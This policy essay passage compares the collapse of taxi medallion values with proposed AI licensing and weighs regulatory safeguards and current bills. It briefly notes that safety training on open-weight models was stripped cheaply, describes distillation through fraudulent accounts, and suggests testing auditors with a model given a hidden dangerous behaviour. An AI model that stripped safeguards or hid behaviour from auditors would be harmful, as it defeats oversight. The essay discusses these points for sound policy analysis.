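The yearly averages come from Bagchi. Flamm (2018), in *The new normal for taxi medallion prices*, reported the sales of 2017 and 2018, when hedge funds had begun buying. The 2021 low and the partial recovery in 2022 come from Chauffeur Driven's *In Depth with Daus*. The two latest prices come from AutoMarketplace (2025), in *NYC Taxi Medallion Prices Climb 24%*.

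Other sources give higher values. The commission's chair told the City Council in February 2025 that medallions were selling for $90,000 to $200,000, according to a transcript on citymeetings.nyc (2025). Marblegate, an investment firm that owns about 15 percent of the city's medallions, valued them at an average of $167,240 in its accounts that June, according to AutoMarketplace's *Marblegate to Open More Taxi Clubhouses as Septuagint Becomes Signal Taxi*. Marblegate might get much less than this accounting value if it tried to sell all 2,104 at once.

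Prices fell further in Philadelphia, where a medallion cost as much as $550,000 at the peak. The Philadelphia Parking Authority's *Applications Completed in September 2025* (2025) lists five sales at $15,000 each.

### Uber or the lenders?

Rosenthal blames reckless lending for much of the crash in medallion prices, though city officials and lenders blamed ride-hailing. Almost all of the hundreds of industry veterans he and his colleagues interviewed thought prices would have collapsed even without Uber.

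Loan terms alone can explain a large part of the rise. At the peak, a typical buyer earned about $5,000 a month and paid about $4,500 of it to lenders. At 5 percent interest, that payment covers the interest on a loan of $1.08 million. If the lender wants the loan repaid in ten years, the same payment supports a loan of only about $424,000, or a price of $530,000 with a 20 percent down payment. Easier loans could therefore double the price of a medallion even if the cab's earnings stayed the same.

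Rosenthal's evidence on why medallion prices fell is less convincing. Revenue per yellow cab fell by only about 10 percent after Uber arrived, while medallion prices eventually fell by 90 percent, and he treats this gap as a sign that Uber was not the main cause. But a small loss of revenue can greatly reduce the rent from a license, because the rent is what remains after other costs.

Suppose a cab takes in $200,000 a year, of which $140,000 pays for the driver, the car and fuel, and the remaining $60,000 is rent. If revenue falls by 10 percent and those costs stay the same, the rent drops by a third, to $40,000. If buyers also stop expecting growth and see a 20 percent chance each year of losing everything, the medallion is worth about $143,000, which is 88 percent less than $1.2 million. Uber could therefore have caused almost the whole collapse without any change in lending.

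Bagchi's 2018 study gives a rough estimate of ride-hailing's effect on medallion prices. The rise in Google searches for Uber between 2013 and 2016 is associated with a drop of about $275,000 in the price of an independent medallion, compared with an actual drop of $343,000 in the average price. For Chicago, the same method gives a drop of about $320,000, which is more than the actual drop of $289,000 in the average price.

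Bagchi's estimate explains more than the entire fall in medallion prices, so it probably includes effects other than Uber's. Searches for Uber rose as lenders were leaving the business, and the calculations include the interest rate on medallion loans but not down payments, repayment periods or how many buyers got loans. The study therefore can't separate drivers who stopped bidding because of Uber from those who could no longer get a loan.

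Taxi revenue fell less in Chicago than in New York, but medallion prices fell more. Bagchi suggests that New York's dense streets kept hailing useful and that its stricter rules for Uber drivers slowed the competition. If so, the comparison is slight evidence that buyers were reacting more to what they expected to happen to taxis than to what taxis were earning at the time.

Medallion prices since the crash are evidence against a purely financial explanation. New York medallions reached $200,000 in 1997, before the worst lending began, and in 2025 they sold for little more than half that, even without adjusting for inflation. The pandemic caused some of the decline. But if loose credit had been the only problem, prices should have returned to roughly their old level once the bad loans were gone. Lending probably explains most of the rise to $1 million and most of the bankruptcies, and ride-hailing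 explains why prices stayed low.

### Who paid for the crash

More than 950 medallion owners had filed for bankruptcy by 2019. At least eight drivers died by suicide in 2018, including three owners with overwhelming loans. Lenders foreclosed on 497 medallions in 2021, according to The City.

In 2021 the city started a $65 million relief program and then agreed on a larger one with Marblegate, which had bought many of the failed credit unions' loans. Marblegate would cut each loan to $200,000. The city would pay $30,000 of that and guarantee the remaining $170,000, which the owner would repay over 20 years at 5 percent interest, or $1,122 a month.

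Interest rates had risen by the time the program began. The City of New York (2022) announced final terms that allowed interest of up to 7.3 percent over 25 years, with payments of at most $1,234 a month. The monthly payment differs little from that in the first version, but an owner who pays the maximum for all 25 years pays about $370,000 in total, about $100,000 more.

*'I Don't See No Future'* (New York Focus, 2024) reports that the city's debt relief program had helped almost 1,800 drivers by May 2024, and that lenders had written off nearly $400 million. Hundreds of other drivers got nothing because their lenders had not joined the program. The city had spent nearly $62 million on the grants, about 7 percent of what it had made from medallions under Bloomberg and de Blasio. A driver who owes $170,000 on a medallion that sells for $115,000 still can't clear the debt by selling it.

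The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission reports that 3,885 medallions, more than a quarter of the total, were in storage at the end of 2024. The cap therefore no longer limited the number of taxis. The crash destroyed the owners' wealth but did little for drivers who lease, as most still do. Khalifeh (2026), in *Fare hikes on yellow taxi cabs could keep drivers out of poverty*, reports that their weekly lease payments have risen by 32 percent since 2022. The average driver takes home $40,000 to $58,000 a year before taxes.

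Uber now sends some of its customers to taxis. In one recent month it forwarded more than 800,000 Manhattan trip requests to them, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2026). This brings medallion owners business, but Uber controls how much.

### Ireland and the truckers

Repeal is quicker than bypass, and in Ireland it took about five weeks from a court ruling. Dublin had limited its taxis since 1978, and by 2000 a license there sold for around 90,000 Irish pounds. The government planned to issue more licenses, most of them to existing holders. Operators of booked cars sued, and on October 13, 2000 the High Court ruled that the government had no authority to restrict taxi numbers in this way. On November 21 the government removed the limit and offered a license to any qualified applicant for 5,000 Irish pounds.

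Nobody would pay £90,000 for a taxi license that the state sold for £5,000. The number of taxis in the country roughly tripled in about two years. License owners sued for compensation and lost because the court held that a license holder has to accept the risk that the law will change. The government later made hardship payments of €3,000 to €15,000, a small part of what a recent buyer had lost.

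In 2010, when drivers complained that there were too many taxis, Ireland stopped issuing new licenses for ordinary taxis but continued to issue them for wheelchair-accessible ones. A 2013 law then banned the sale of licenses, so the new shortage could not push their resale price to £90,000 again.

American trucking companies lost a similar asset in 1980. The Interstate Commerce Commission had granted them operating rights to carry certain goods on certain routes, and a company that wanted to expand often had to buy another company's rights. After Congress opened the industry to more competition in July, the board that sets American accounting rules told truckers to write off any value their interstate rights still had on their books. By 1990 there were more than 40,000 licensed carriers, over twice as many as in 1980.

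Congress offered no direct compensation, but in 1981 it let truckers deduct what they had paid for the rights from their taxable income over five years. At the 46 percent tax rate of the time, a profitable company that had paid $1 million saved $460,000 in tax. The firms that had collected the original windfall, by receiving their rights for free in the 1930s, had no purchase price to deduct, so the tax break went to the later buyers in Tullock's trap.

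The 1980 law ended the scarcity of trucking licenses but kept the license and its safety requirements. Applicants still had to show they were "fit, willing, and able" to do the work, and most had to carry at least $750,000 in liability insurance. Fatal truck crashes per mile fell during the 1980s, as did fatal car crashes per mile, so opening the industry at least didn't produce the disaster its opponents had predicted.

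An AI license without a statute behind it would be easier to end. The White House could drop its practice of clearing new models at any time, which would remove both the safety checks and any advantage the practice gave to approved companies.

### Ways around an AI license

If the United States required developers to get approval before releasing any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, dangerous capabilities could still reach people or cause harm in several ways.

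| Route | What the license would miss | What limits the route |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Copies that users have already downloaded | Their developers trail the leaders |
| Developers abroad | Training and release in another country | Access to advanced chips |
| Cheaper training | Equally capable models below the threshold | The pace of technical progress |
| Copying through outputs | A new model trained on a licensed model's answers | Checks on customers and bulk use |
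| Internal use | A model that the developer never releases | Rules that apply before release |

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or change it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in October 2025 that such models matched the leading closed ones after about three months on average. A year earlier, it had found lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. The two estimates used different methods, so the gap may not have shrunk that much, and it may have changed since 2025.

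If open-weight models trail the leading models by three months and the government takes three months to approve a model, an unlicensed equivalent could appear on the day the licensed one does. The license would then delay only the companies that obey it. This assumes open-weight developers don't need the leaders' models to make progress. If they learn by studying those models after release, holding back a release would slow them too.

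Safeguards are also easy to remove once the weights are public. In 2023 Palisade Research undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese developers, so the first two routes overlap. An American regulator could forbid domestic cloud companies from hosting an unapproved Chinese model. Most businesses would comply, but a criminal could download the model anyway.

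### Slipping under the threshold

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months.

At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need a fifth as many in about 19 months, though the uncertainty range runs from one year to nearly three.

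Small developers may gain less from algorithmic progress than the average suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the measured improvement came from changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. If that is right, a big company could get under the threshold fairly soon, while a small group with a few hundred chips would have to wait longer. Both studies mainly cover the first stage of training, so they provide little evidence about improvements in reinforcement learning.

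### Learning from someone else's model

A developer can also save money by training a model on the answers of a better one, which researchers call distillation. DeepSeek tested this in January 2025. It trained one copy of a mid-sized model with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that copy solved 47 percent of the problems on a difficult American mathematics exam. A second copy, trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning produced by DeepSeek's much larger R1 model, solved 72.6 percent.

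DeepSeek could see everything R1 wrote while reasoning. An outsider copying a closed model often gets only the final answer and a summary, so the gain would probably be smaller, though evidently still worth the trouble. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic had a reason to publicize this, since it favors strict controls on chip sales to China. But copying on this scale is hard to spot, because it averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily match.

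A release license can't prevent distillation, because approval is what makes the answers available to customers. Checking who the customers are would do more.

### The model that stays inside

A developer would not need a loophole to use its own model internally under a release license. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. During those seven months, a release license would have had no effect on what its employees did with the model.

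Slow approval could weaken a licensing system further if licenses cover only sales. A company that can't sell a finished model for six months could still use it to write code, run experiments and train a successor. Regulators would then be examining a model that its developer considered out of date, while the company used a more capable one without their oversight. The SAFE AI Act draft would avoid this by covering internal use too.

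### Why AI bypass is more dangerous

When Uber bypassed the medallion, most of the people who lost money were medallion owners and lenders. Riders got more cars, though the streets got more crowded. Uber's New York drivers needed the same city license as taxi drivers, so they avoided the cap on taxis but still had to meet the safety standard.

Someone who bypasses an AI license also bypasses the safety standard. The harm falls on people outside the transaction, such as patients at a hospital that a hacker shuts down with an unapproved model.

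A strict license can increase total harm if it drives enough customers to unlicensed models. Suppose that, without a license, each customer's use of AI causes 3 units of harm on average. Licensed models cut this to 1 unit, but unlicensed foreign models cause 10. If more than 22 percent of customers switch to the unlicensed models, total harm is higher than it was without the license. For the worst dangers, the percentage hardly matters, since a single customer with a model that can help make a biological weapon may be enough to cause a disaster.

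Closing off downloadable models would make the license more effective, but also more valuable to its holders, because they would face less competition. Anyone worried about both safety and monopoly therefore faces a trade-off.

### Are chips easier to watch than cars?

Supporters of licensing can reasonably answer the comparison with Uber by pointing out that almost anyone can buy a car and drive it for money, while very few organizations can train a frontier model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that regulators can detect advanced chips, count them and deny them to particular buyers, because only a handful of companies make them. One Dutch company, ASML, builds all the machines that print the most advanced chips.

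Rough arithmetic supports this. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw around 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes use. A power company will notice a customer that large, so an unlicensed run would be harder to hide than an illegal cab.

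Training runs become harder to detect as they need less computing power. A run that needs a fifth of the computing power uses about 5,800 chips and 8 megawatts, so its facility looks like many ordinary data centers. Monitoring large data centers also doesn't stop people from running a model whose weights are already public, because even a very large model can run on a single eight-chip server.

Chips also cross borders illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. If one company had all 140,000 and they were H100s, it could do almost five training runs of 10^26 operations at once. But the chips went to many buyers, so the smuggling probably supported far fewer large runs.

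New York's experience also suggests that seeing a bypass isn't enough to stop it. The city licensed all of Uber's cars and has collected monthly records of their trips since 2015, but it didn't limit the bypass until 2018. An AI regulator could likewise know exactly where a model is being trained and still have no legal power over it, because the data center is abroad, the run is under the threshold or the developer doesn't plan to release the model.

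## Rules that keep an AI license tied to safety

Most of the damage from taxi medallions came from fixing their number and letting owners sell them, and hardly any came from inspecting cars and testing drivers. A legislature writing an AI license can choose different rules. Governments have tried most of the rules below in other industries, with mixed results, and some of them conflict with each other.

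### Admit everyone who passes

An AI license should be open to every developer that meets a published standard, so that officials can't refuse a qualified newcomer because they think the industry already has enough companies. The United States has licensed airlines this way since Congress deregulated them in 1978. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must still certify that an airline can fly safely, but no agency decides whether the country needs another one. The rate of fatal accidents kept falling after deregulation.

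Open entry gives inspectors more work, so a regulator that can't refuse newcomers needs enough staff to watch them. ValuJet, a discount airline that began flying in 1993, grew quickly, and in May 1996 one of its planes crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. Three months earlier, FAA staff had suggested that the agency consider recertifying the airline. Congress's auditors reported later that year that new airlines had higher accident rates than established ones.

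### Sparing small developers

Exempting small developers keeps compliance costs from driving them out, but companies adjust to stay below thresholds. Many French labor rules apply from 50 employees, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found an unusually large number of firms with 49.

A threshold based on computing power is even easier to stay under, because a developer can argue about which computing counts. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask whether a law should count the computing used to produce artificial training data, or a training run that failed and had to restart. They also note that OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below 10^26 operations, although it beat many larger models at mathematics and coding. They would base coverage on a company's total yearly spending on AI research or computing.

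Companies can also lobby to move a threshold. After the 2008 crisis, Congress imposed stricter supervision on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The head of Silicon Valley Bank asked for a higher threshold in 2015, and in 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion. The bank had about $209 billion when it failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve, in its own review, partly blamed the looser rules. The House text of the July FRONTIER Act would make this kind of change easy. It requires a review at least every two years, but only of whether to raise the thresholds.

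Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes measuring the danger of models that developers use internally by multiplying the computing used to train a model by two scores between 0 and 1. One score is for how independently the model acts, and the other is for how many systems and people it can affect. A model that scores 0.5 on each would rate the same as a model that scores 1 on each but was trained with a quarter of the computing. A sealed-off model would rate almost zero, so Mehta sets a minimum for very capable models. The scores are estimates, and developers would dispute them.

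Combining a spending test with a test for dangerous abilities seems best. A developer's spending would determine whether it has routine duties, and the regulator could examine any developer, however small, whose model showed a dangerous ability named in the law. Small developers would face some uncertainty, but most would never need an examination.

### Licenses that run out

When a license expires, its holder must prove again that it deserves one. For example, in 1993 the European Union began a review that required pesticide manufacturers to submit modern safety evidence for the roughly 1,000 active ingredients then on sale. About 250 had passed by the time the review ended in 2009.

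Only about 70 failed on the evidence. Most of the others disappeared because no company submitted a complete file, often because sales wouldn't have covered the cost of the tests. The review removed products that an older approval would have protected, and probably some safe ones too.

Renewal achieves little if it is a formality. American broadcasters renew their licenses every eight years, but the FCC rarely refuses, and since 1996 the law has barred it from considering whether a rival applicant would do better.

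Short license terms can also discourage investment, including investment in safety. Suppose a secure data center costs $1 billion and earns $250 million a year. At 8 percent interest, it takes about five years to pay for itself, but a three-year license guarantees earnings worth only $644 million today. The developer would still build it if it expected at least a 34 percent chance of renewal for another seven years. A clear renewal test can therefore encourage investment as much as a longer term.

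A data center's license could reasonably last ten years, with inspections, but approval of a model should end when the developer changes the model substantially. The evidence for a new approval also has to be good. Mehta would weight each hour of testing by the tester's access to the model, with illustrative weights of 1 for full access and 0.2 for access only through the public interface. With those weights, 500 hours of outside testing through the interface would count as much as 100 hours with full access.

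### When the license or the company changes hands

Massachusetts has limited the number of liquor licenses in Boston since the end of Prohibition, and restaurants have paid $500,000 or more for one. In 2024 the state gave the city 225 more licenses, most for neighborhoods with few licensed restaurants. Nearly all of the new licenses are non-transferable, so an owner who closes has to return the license to the city.

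The new nontransferable licenses let someone open a restaurant without first finding half a million dollars. But the owner can't use the license as security for a loan or sell it with the business, and it is too early to know whether that makes these restaurants less likely to survive. Banning sales prevents a resale price but doesn't end the shortage. The law also left the older licenses transferable, so many restaurants elsewhere in the city still have to buy one.

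Banning the sale of an AI license would accomplish little if a buyer could acquire the whole company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must consent in writing before anyone transfers an American nuclear reactor's license, including by selling the company that holds it. The commission checks whether the buyer has the money and skill to run the reactor safely.

The July FRONTIER Act would require much less. A large developer would file a statement naming its owners and renew it every year, or sooner if a frontier model changed hands. The filing would not trigger a safety review. A publicly traded developer would have to name only owners of at least 50 percent, so it could leave out an investor with 49 percent.

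Reviewing a takeover takes time, which is dangerous if a developer is failing and its security staff are leaving. The regulator should be able to approve a temporary owner within days.

### No right to compensation

A legislature can specify that a license is not property and that the government will not pay for its lost value. Congress did this in the Taylor Grazing Act of 1934 for permits to graze cattle on federal land. Ranches with permits sold for more anyway, and banks lent against the permits. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that when the government took a ranch, it did not have to pay for the value the permits had added.

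The clause saved the government money in court, but it didn't stop buyers from paying for permits or ranchers from fighting cuts to their herds. It works better alongside open entry, which keeps the license from gaining much value.

Officials must still follow a fair procedure to cancel a license, even if the holder is denied compensation. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

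### Written reasons and a judge

Favoritism is hard to detect when regulators don't explain their decisions. The remedy is to require written reasons and let a court review them, as a federal appeals court did when it struck down the FCC's preference for owner-managed stations.

The July FRONTIER Act does this well for emergency orders, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. A provisional order against a model would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the government could renew an order only if it made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Officials could not use any other federal power to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, though they might still use export controls by citing a different reason.

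Court review can make an agency reluctant to set rules. In the 1970s, courts overturned several standards set by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The agency then wrote fewer standards and relied more on recalls, which are easier to defend in court but usually come after people have found the defect on the road. For AI, a court could leave an emergency order in force while it reviews the agency's reasons, so that a developer can't release a dangerous model just by suing.

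### What deadlines do to reviewers

Deadlines are the obvious way to shorten waits like those for the BitLicense. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers. In return, the agency committed to act on most applications by a set date, and reviews became much faster.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that drug approvals bunched up in the two months before the deadlines. Drugs approved in those months had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of a new warning of the most serious kind, compared with drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so the first figure could plausibly be anything from 1.3 to 28.

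FDA staff disputed the data, and difficult drugs may simply take longer to review. But in a 2012 study, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems with drugs approved just before a deadline, and suggested that time pressure had cut short the last stage of discussion. The evidence is good enough that an AI regulator should be careful about deadlines, especially since its tests are less reliable than drug trials.

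The effect of a testing requirement depends heavily on what happens when testers miss the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which a federal body tests each model before release, but the developer may release it if the testing isn't finished in time. Under that rule, the requirement's strength depends on the testers' capacity. If they can finish ten models a year and developers submit fifteen, five can be released without a full test. If the law instead makes developers wait, the backlog grows by five models a year.

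A better rule would require the agency to decide by the deadline or publish which test remains unfinished and why it matters. The agency could then take one extension of fixed length, after which the developer could ask a court to order a decision. The agency would still need enough staff to finish its reviews on time.

### Who pays the regulator

A regulator funded by its licensees' fees may be afraid of losing those licensees. The Office of Thrift Supervision oversaw savings banks, which could often move to another regulator by changing their type of license. Washington Mutual supplied as much as 15 percent of the office's budget. The office knew about the bank's bad lending for years and did little to stop it. In 2008, Washington Mutual became the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress later abolished the office.

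An AI regulator funded by fees from five large licensees would lose about a fifth of those fees if it closed one. To avoid this, Congress could fund the agency from taxes, or set a levy that a developer owes whether or not it keeps its license. Tax funding would let a hostile Congress cut the agency's budget, so a levy set several years ahead seems safer. The fees in the July FRONTIER Act cover only the cost of registering large developers.

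### Safety and promotion in separate agencies

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission both to promote nuclear power and to keep it safe. Critics came to believe that the commission was putting promotion ahead of safety, and in 1974 Congress split it up, giving safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to another agency.

The NRC inherited much of the old commission's staff. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old attitude toward promoting nuclear power still influenced the regulator, so creating a separate agency is only a first step. Separation also has a drawback, since an agency responsible only for safety is blamed for accidents but not for useful reactors that nobody builds. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear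 energy.

The three main AI bills would all put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists mainly to promote American business. The department's AI testing body, CAISI, has already moved in that direction. Mehta notes that the government redirected it toward standards and innovation in 2025.

### Jobs on the other side

An official who hopes to work for a developer may go easy on it, though research on this is mixed. Patent examiners have approved more applications from firms that later hired them, but a study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission found that those who left to defend companies had generally been tougher enforcers than their colleagues. Winning hard cases can show future employers that a lawyer is skilled, while an examiner can quietly do them a favor.

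A complete ban on moving to industry would make hiring very difficult because, as Smith points out, most machine learning experts work in industry or universities. The field is also small. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, has one contributor who now works for the state office that receives reports of AI incidents, one at Anthropic and another at OpenAI.

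A narrower rule would bar officials for two years from working for a developer whose model they had examined, and bar new officials from reviewing a recent employer. The agency should pay officials well enough to make these restrictions bearable.

### Giving critics a formal role

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that an industry may capture a regulator that deals with it alone. They proposed giving a public interest group the same information as the regulator, a place in its negotiations with the industry, and the same right to go to court. The industry could capture that group too, so they wanted other groups to be able to compete for the role.

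The Atomic Energy Commission's 1972–73 hearings on emergency cooling for reactors support their argument. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had a right to take part, brought out doubts among the commission's own experts, and the commission then tightened its rules. But the hearings lasted about a year and a half, longer than a frontier model stays at the frontier.

In AI licensing, critics with security clearances could examine the evidence during the normal review period and publish a dissent, but they could not pause the review. California requires utilities to reimburse consumer groups that contribute substantially to cases about electricity rates, and AI developers could fund critics the same way.

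State governments can be a second check. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as a floor, meaning that states could set stricter protections. A company that captured the federal regulator would still have to follow state rules, although every developer would have to follow more than one set of rules.

### What the Constitution allows

Requiring a license to publish something is a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it occurs, and American courts are very suspicious of those. It is unclear whether releasing a model counts as speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a license to publish his encryption program. A district court held that the code was speech, but the case ended without a binding precedent.

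Even if the First Amendment applies, Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing system with proper safeguards. The Supreme Court described such safeguards in a 1965 film censorship case. The censor had to act within a short, fixed time and bear the burden of proof, and a court had to be able to rule promptly. If courts applied that test to AI, deadlines and judicial review would be legal requirements as well as good policy, and the White House's secret practice would be very hard to defend.

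Keeping AI research secret would be harder to justify than licensing models. Mark and Scher think the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

Congress would also have to authorize licensing clearly, because courts are reluctant to find such an important power in an old or vague statute. The usual process for writing regulations, with public notice and comment, may then be too slow for AI. Congress cannot easily shield a regulator from the president, either. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred the president from dismissing the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau without cause.

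### Duties without permission

Many of these problems disappear if developers don't need a license, because there is no queue and nothing to sell. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the overall conduct of the five to ten American companies that build the most powerful systems. Each company's duties could include protecting secret algorithms and watching for employees who might sabotage its safety systems. The proposal leaves open how strict the duties should be. Under this approach, a company that spends little could escape the duties, and the regulator might act only after harm has occurred.

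In September 2026, senators discussed a related idea, a duty of care for AI developers. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care keeps entry open, but officials would have a lot of discretion until courts or regulations define "reasonable."

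### Liability with insurance

Law360 reports in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* that a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Lawsuits alone give a developer too little reason to prevent harms larger than it could pay for, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance could reduce this problem, but it can also make a company careless, because the insurer pays for its accidents. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's monitoring and pricing outweigh that effect.

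Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, favors a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single mutual insurer that the developers own together. A developer could not meet the requirement by setting up an insurer just for itself.

In the earlier example, a developer worth $100 billion had no financial reason to buy a $3 billion safeguard against a 1 percent chance of a $2 trillion disaster. Suppose five such developers had to cover one another's damages with everything they owned. The other four together would then face an expected loss of $4 billion, so they would gain by insisting on the safeguard, or even by paying for it. No realistic law would demand that much, but American nuclear law has a milder rule that makes the owners of all other reactors contribute to the damages after a serious accident at one.

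A single insurer could in effect become a licensing agency. If the law required insurance and the developers' own mutual were the only insurer, a newcomer that the mutual refused to insure could not operate. The mutual would need published terms and a duty to insure anyone who met them, as a licensing agency would.

Insurance also depends on developers being liable for harm. In the Institute for Law & AI's *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report* (2025), Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold say that insurance complements clear liability but can't replace it. They warn against exempting developers from lawsuits in return for following safety rules while nobody is sure which rules work.

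### Disclosure with audits

Regulators don't yet know which rules work. Ziosi explains that California's SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence and gives the government ways to check it. That information can support better rules later. Developers must review their safety frameworks every year and report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*.

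How well an audit requirement works depends on the auditors. The Indian state of Gujarat required factories to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported false readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment with 473 factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

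The FRONTIER Act uses only part of this method. Verifiers would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to soften a draft. But the developer would still choose and pay the verifier. With so few large developers, the government could easily assign verifiers itself. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testing might even be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry.

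Disclosure, audits and insurance should probably come first for most models, because they create little license rent and produce information that a licensing agency would need anyway. But none of them reliably prevents a first irreversible accident. That supports a narrow license for models with specific, testable and extremely dangerous abilities, but is a weak argument for licensing every frontier model.

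### Scoring the current bills

The table scores current practice and three bills on how well they resist capture and entrenchment. A dash means the published accounts are inconclusive on that point.

| Rule | White House practice | FRONTIER Act, July | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open entry under a published standard | No | Yes | – | Partly; growth limits could stop developers that pass |
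| Small developers spared, dangerous ones covered | – | Partly; low revenue exempts some big spenders | – | – |
| Fresh evidence | Partly; officials have reviewed some new models | Yes for the largest; reports at least every six months | Yes; approval before release | Yes; tests before internal use or release |
| Safety review when owners change | – | No; only a new filing | – | – |
| Written reasons and court review | No | Yes for emergency orders | – | Partly; sponsors promise due process |
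| Time limits on the government | No | Yes for emergency orders | – | – |
| Separation from industry promotion | No | No | No | No |
| Formal role for critics | No | Partly; the public can report incidents | – | – |

The FRONTIER Act does best partly because it requires less of developers. It doesn't require approval before release, so it can't create a backlog of unapproved models. Policy Gradients, a newsletter of the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that the law would test the adequacy of safety frameworks only at the very largest developers.

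Even the largest developers would not have to hire a verifier until one year after the government licensed the first one with room for a client. A slow or reluctant agency would therefore leave them free of the bill's main safety check, indefinitely if it never licensed such a verifier. A fixed starting date, with government testers ready to do the checks if no verifier is available, would solve this.

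MONITOR and SAFE would require more safety than the third bill, so they need the protections more. Hashim and colleagues rate SAFE the strongest of the three, mainly because no earlier bill dealt directly with the pace of AI development and recursive self-improvement. SAFE would also place government evaluators inside the companies. Evaluators who spend years in one company's offices may come to see its problems as the company does, so the bill should rotate them. MONITOR should specify what happens when its verifiers are too busy to assess a model.

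### Signs that a license is failing

Since no rule will work perfectly, the regulator should publish figures that show when the license has begun to protect its holders from competition. The limits below are suggestions.

| Sign | What to count | When to investigate | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decision | Days from first contact to final answer | The slowest tenth wait more than a quarter of a model's competitive life | Some models need more tests |
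| Refusals by applicant size | Refusals, withdrawals and abandoned applications | Small applicants do worse with similar test results | Small developers have weaker security |
| New entrants | Developers getting a first license each year | None for two years while new developers appear abroad | Training has become more expensive |
| Premium for licensed companies | Takeover price beyond the value of staff, computers and models | The premium exceeds the cost of qualifying, including delay | The buyer is paying for a good reputation |
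| Safety findings that changed a decision | Reviews that led to a fix, a condition or a refusal | None in a long series of reviews | Developers fix problems before applying |

The regulator should measure processing time from an applicant's first contact, because it could otherwise look fast by declaring applications incomplete. It should count abandoned applications for the same reason, and also watch for a drop in applications like the one for new bank charters.

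With so few developers, chance alone can produce a large gap in refusal rates. Suppose a regulator refuses two of four small applicants and one of ten large ones. If it had picked the three refusals at random, at least two would have been small applicants about 18 percent of the time. A gap like that justifies reading the application files, but it doesn't prove bias.

The number of safety findings is the most important of these figures and the hardest to interpret, because a review that never finds a problem may mean that the models are safe or that the testing is poor. Planting faults can help show which is true. In 2015, undercover investigators got banned items past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Records of confiscated items would not have revealed this failure. An AI regulator could give its auditors a model with a hidden dangerous behavior and count how many of them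 found it.

The agency shouldn't be the only one to compile these figures. The FRONTIER Act already requires the Government Accountability Office to report on the verifiers every year, and Congress could add all five measures to that report.
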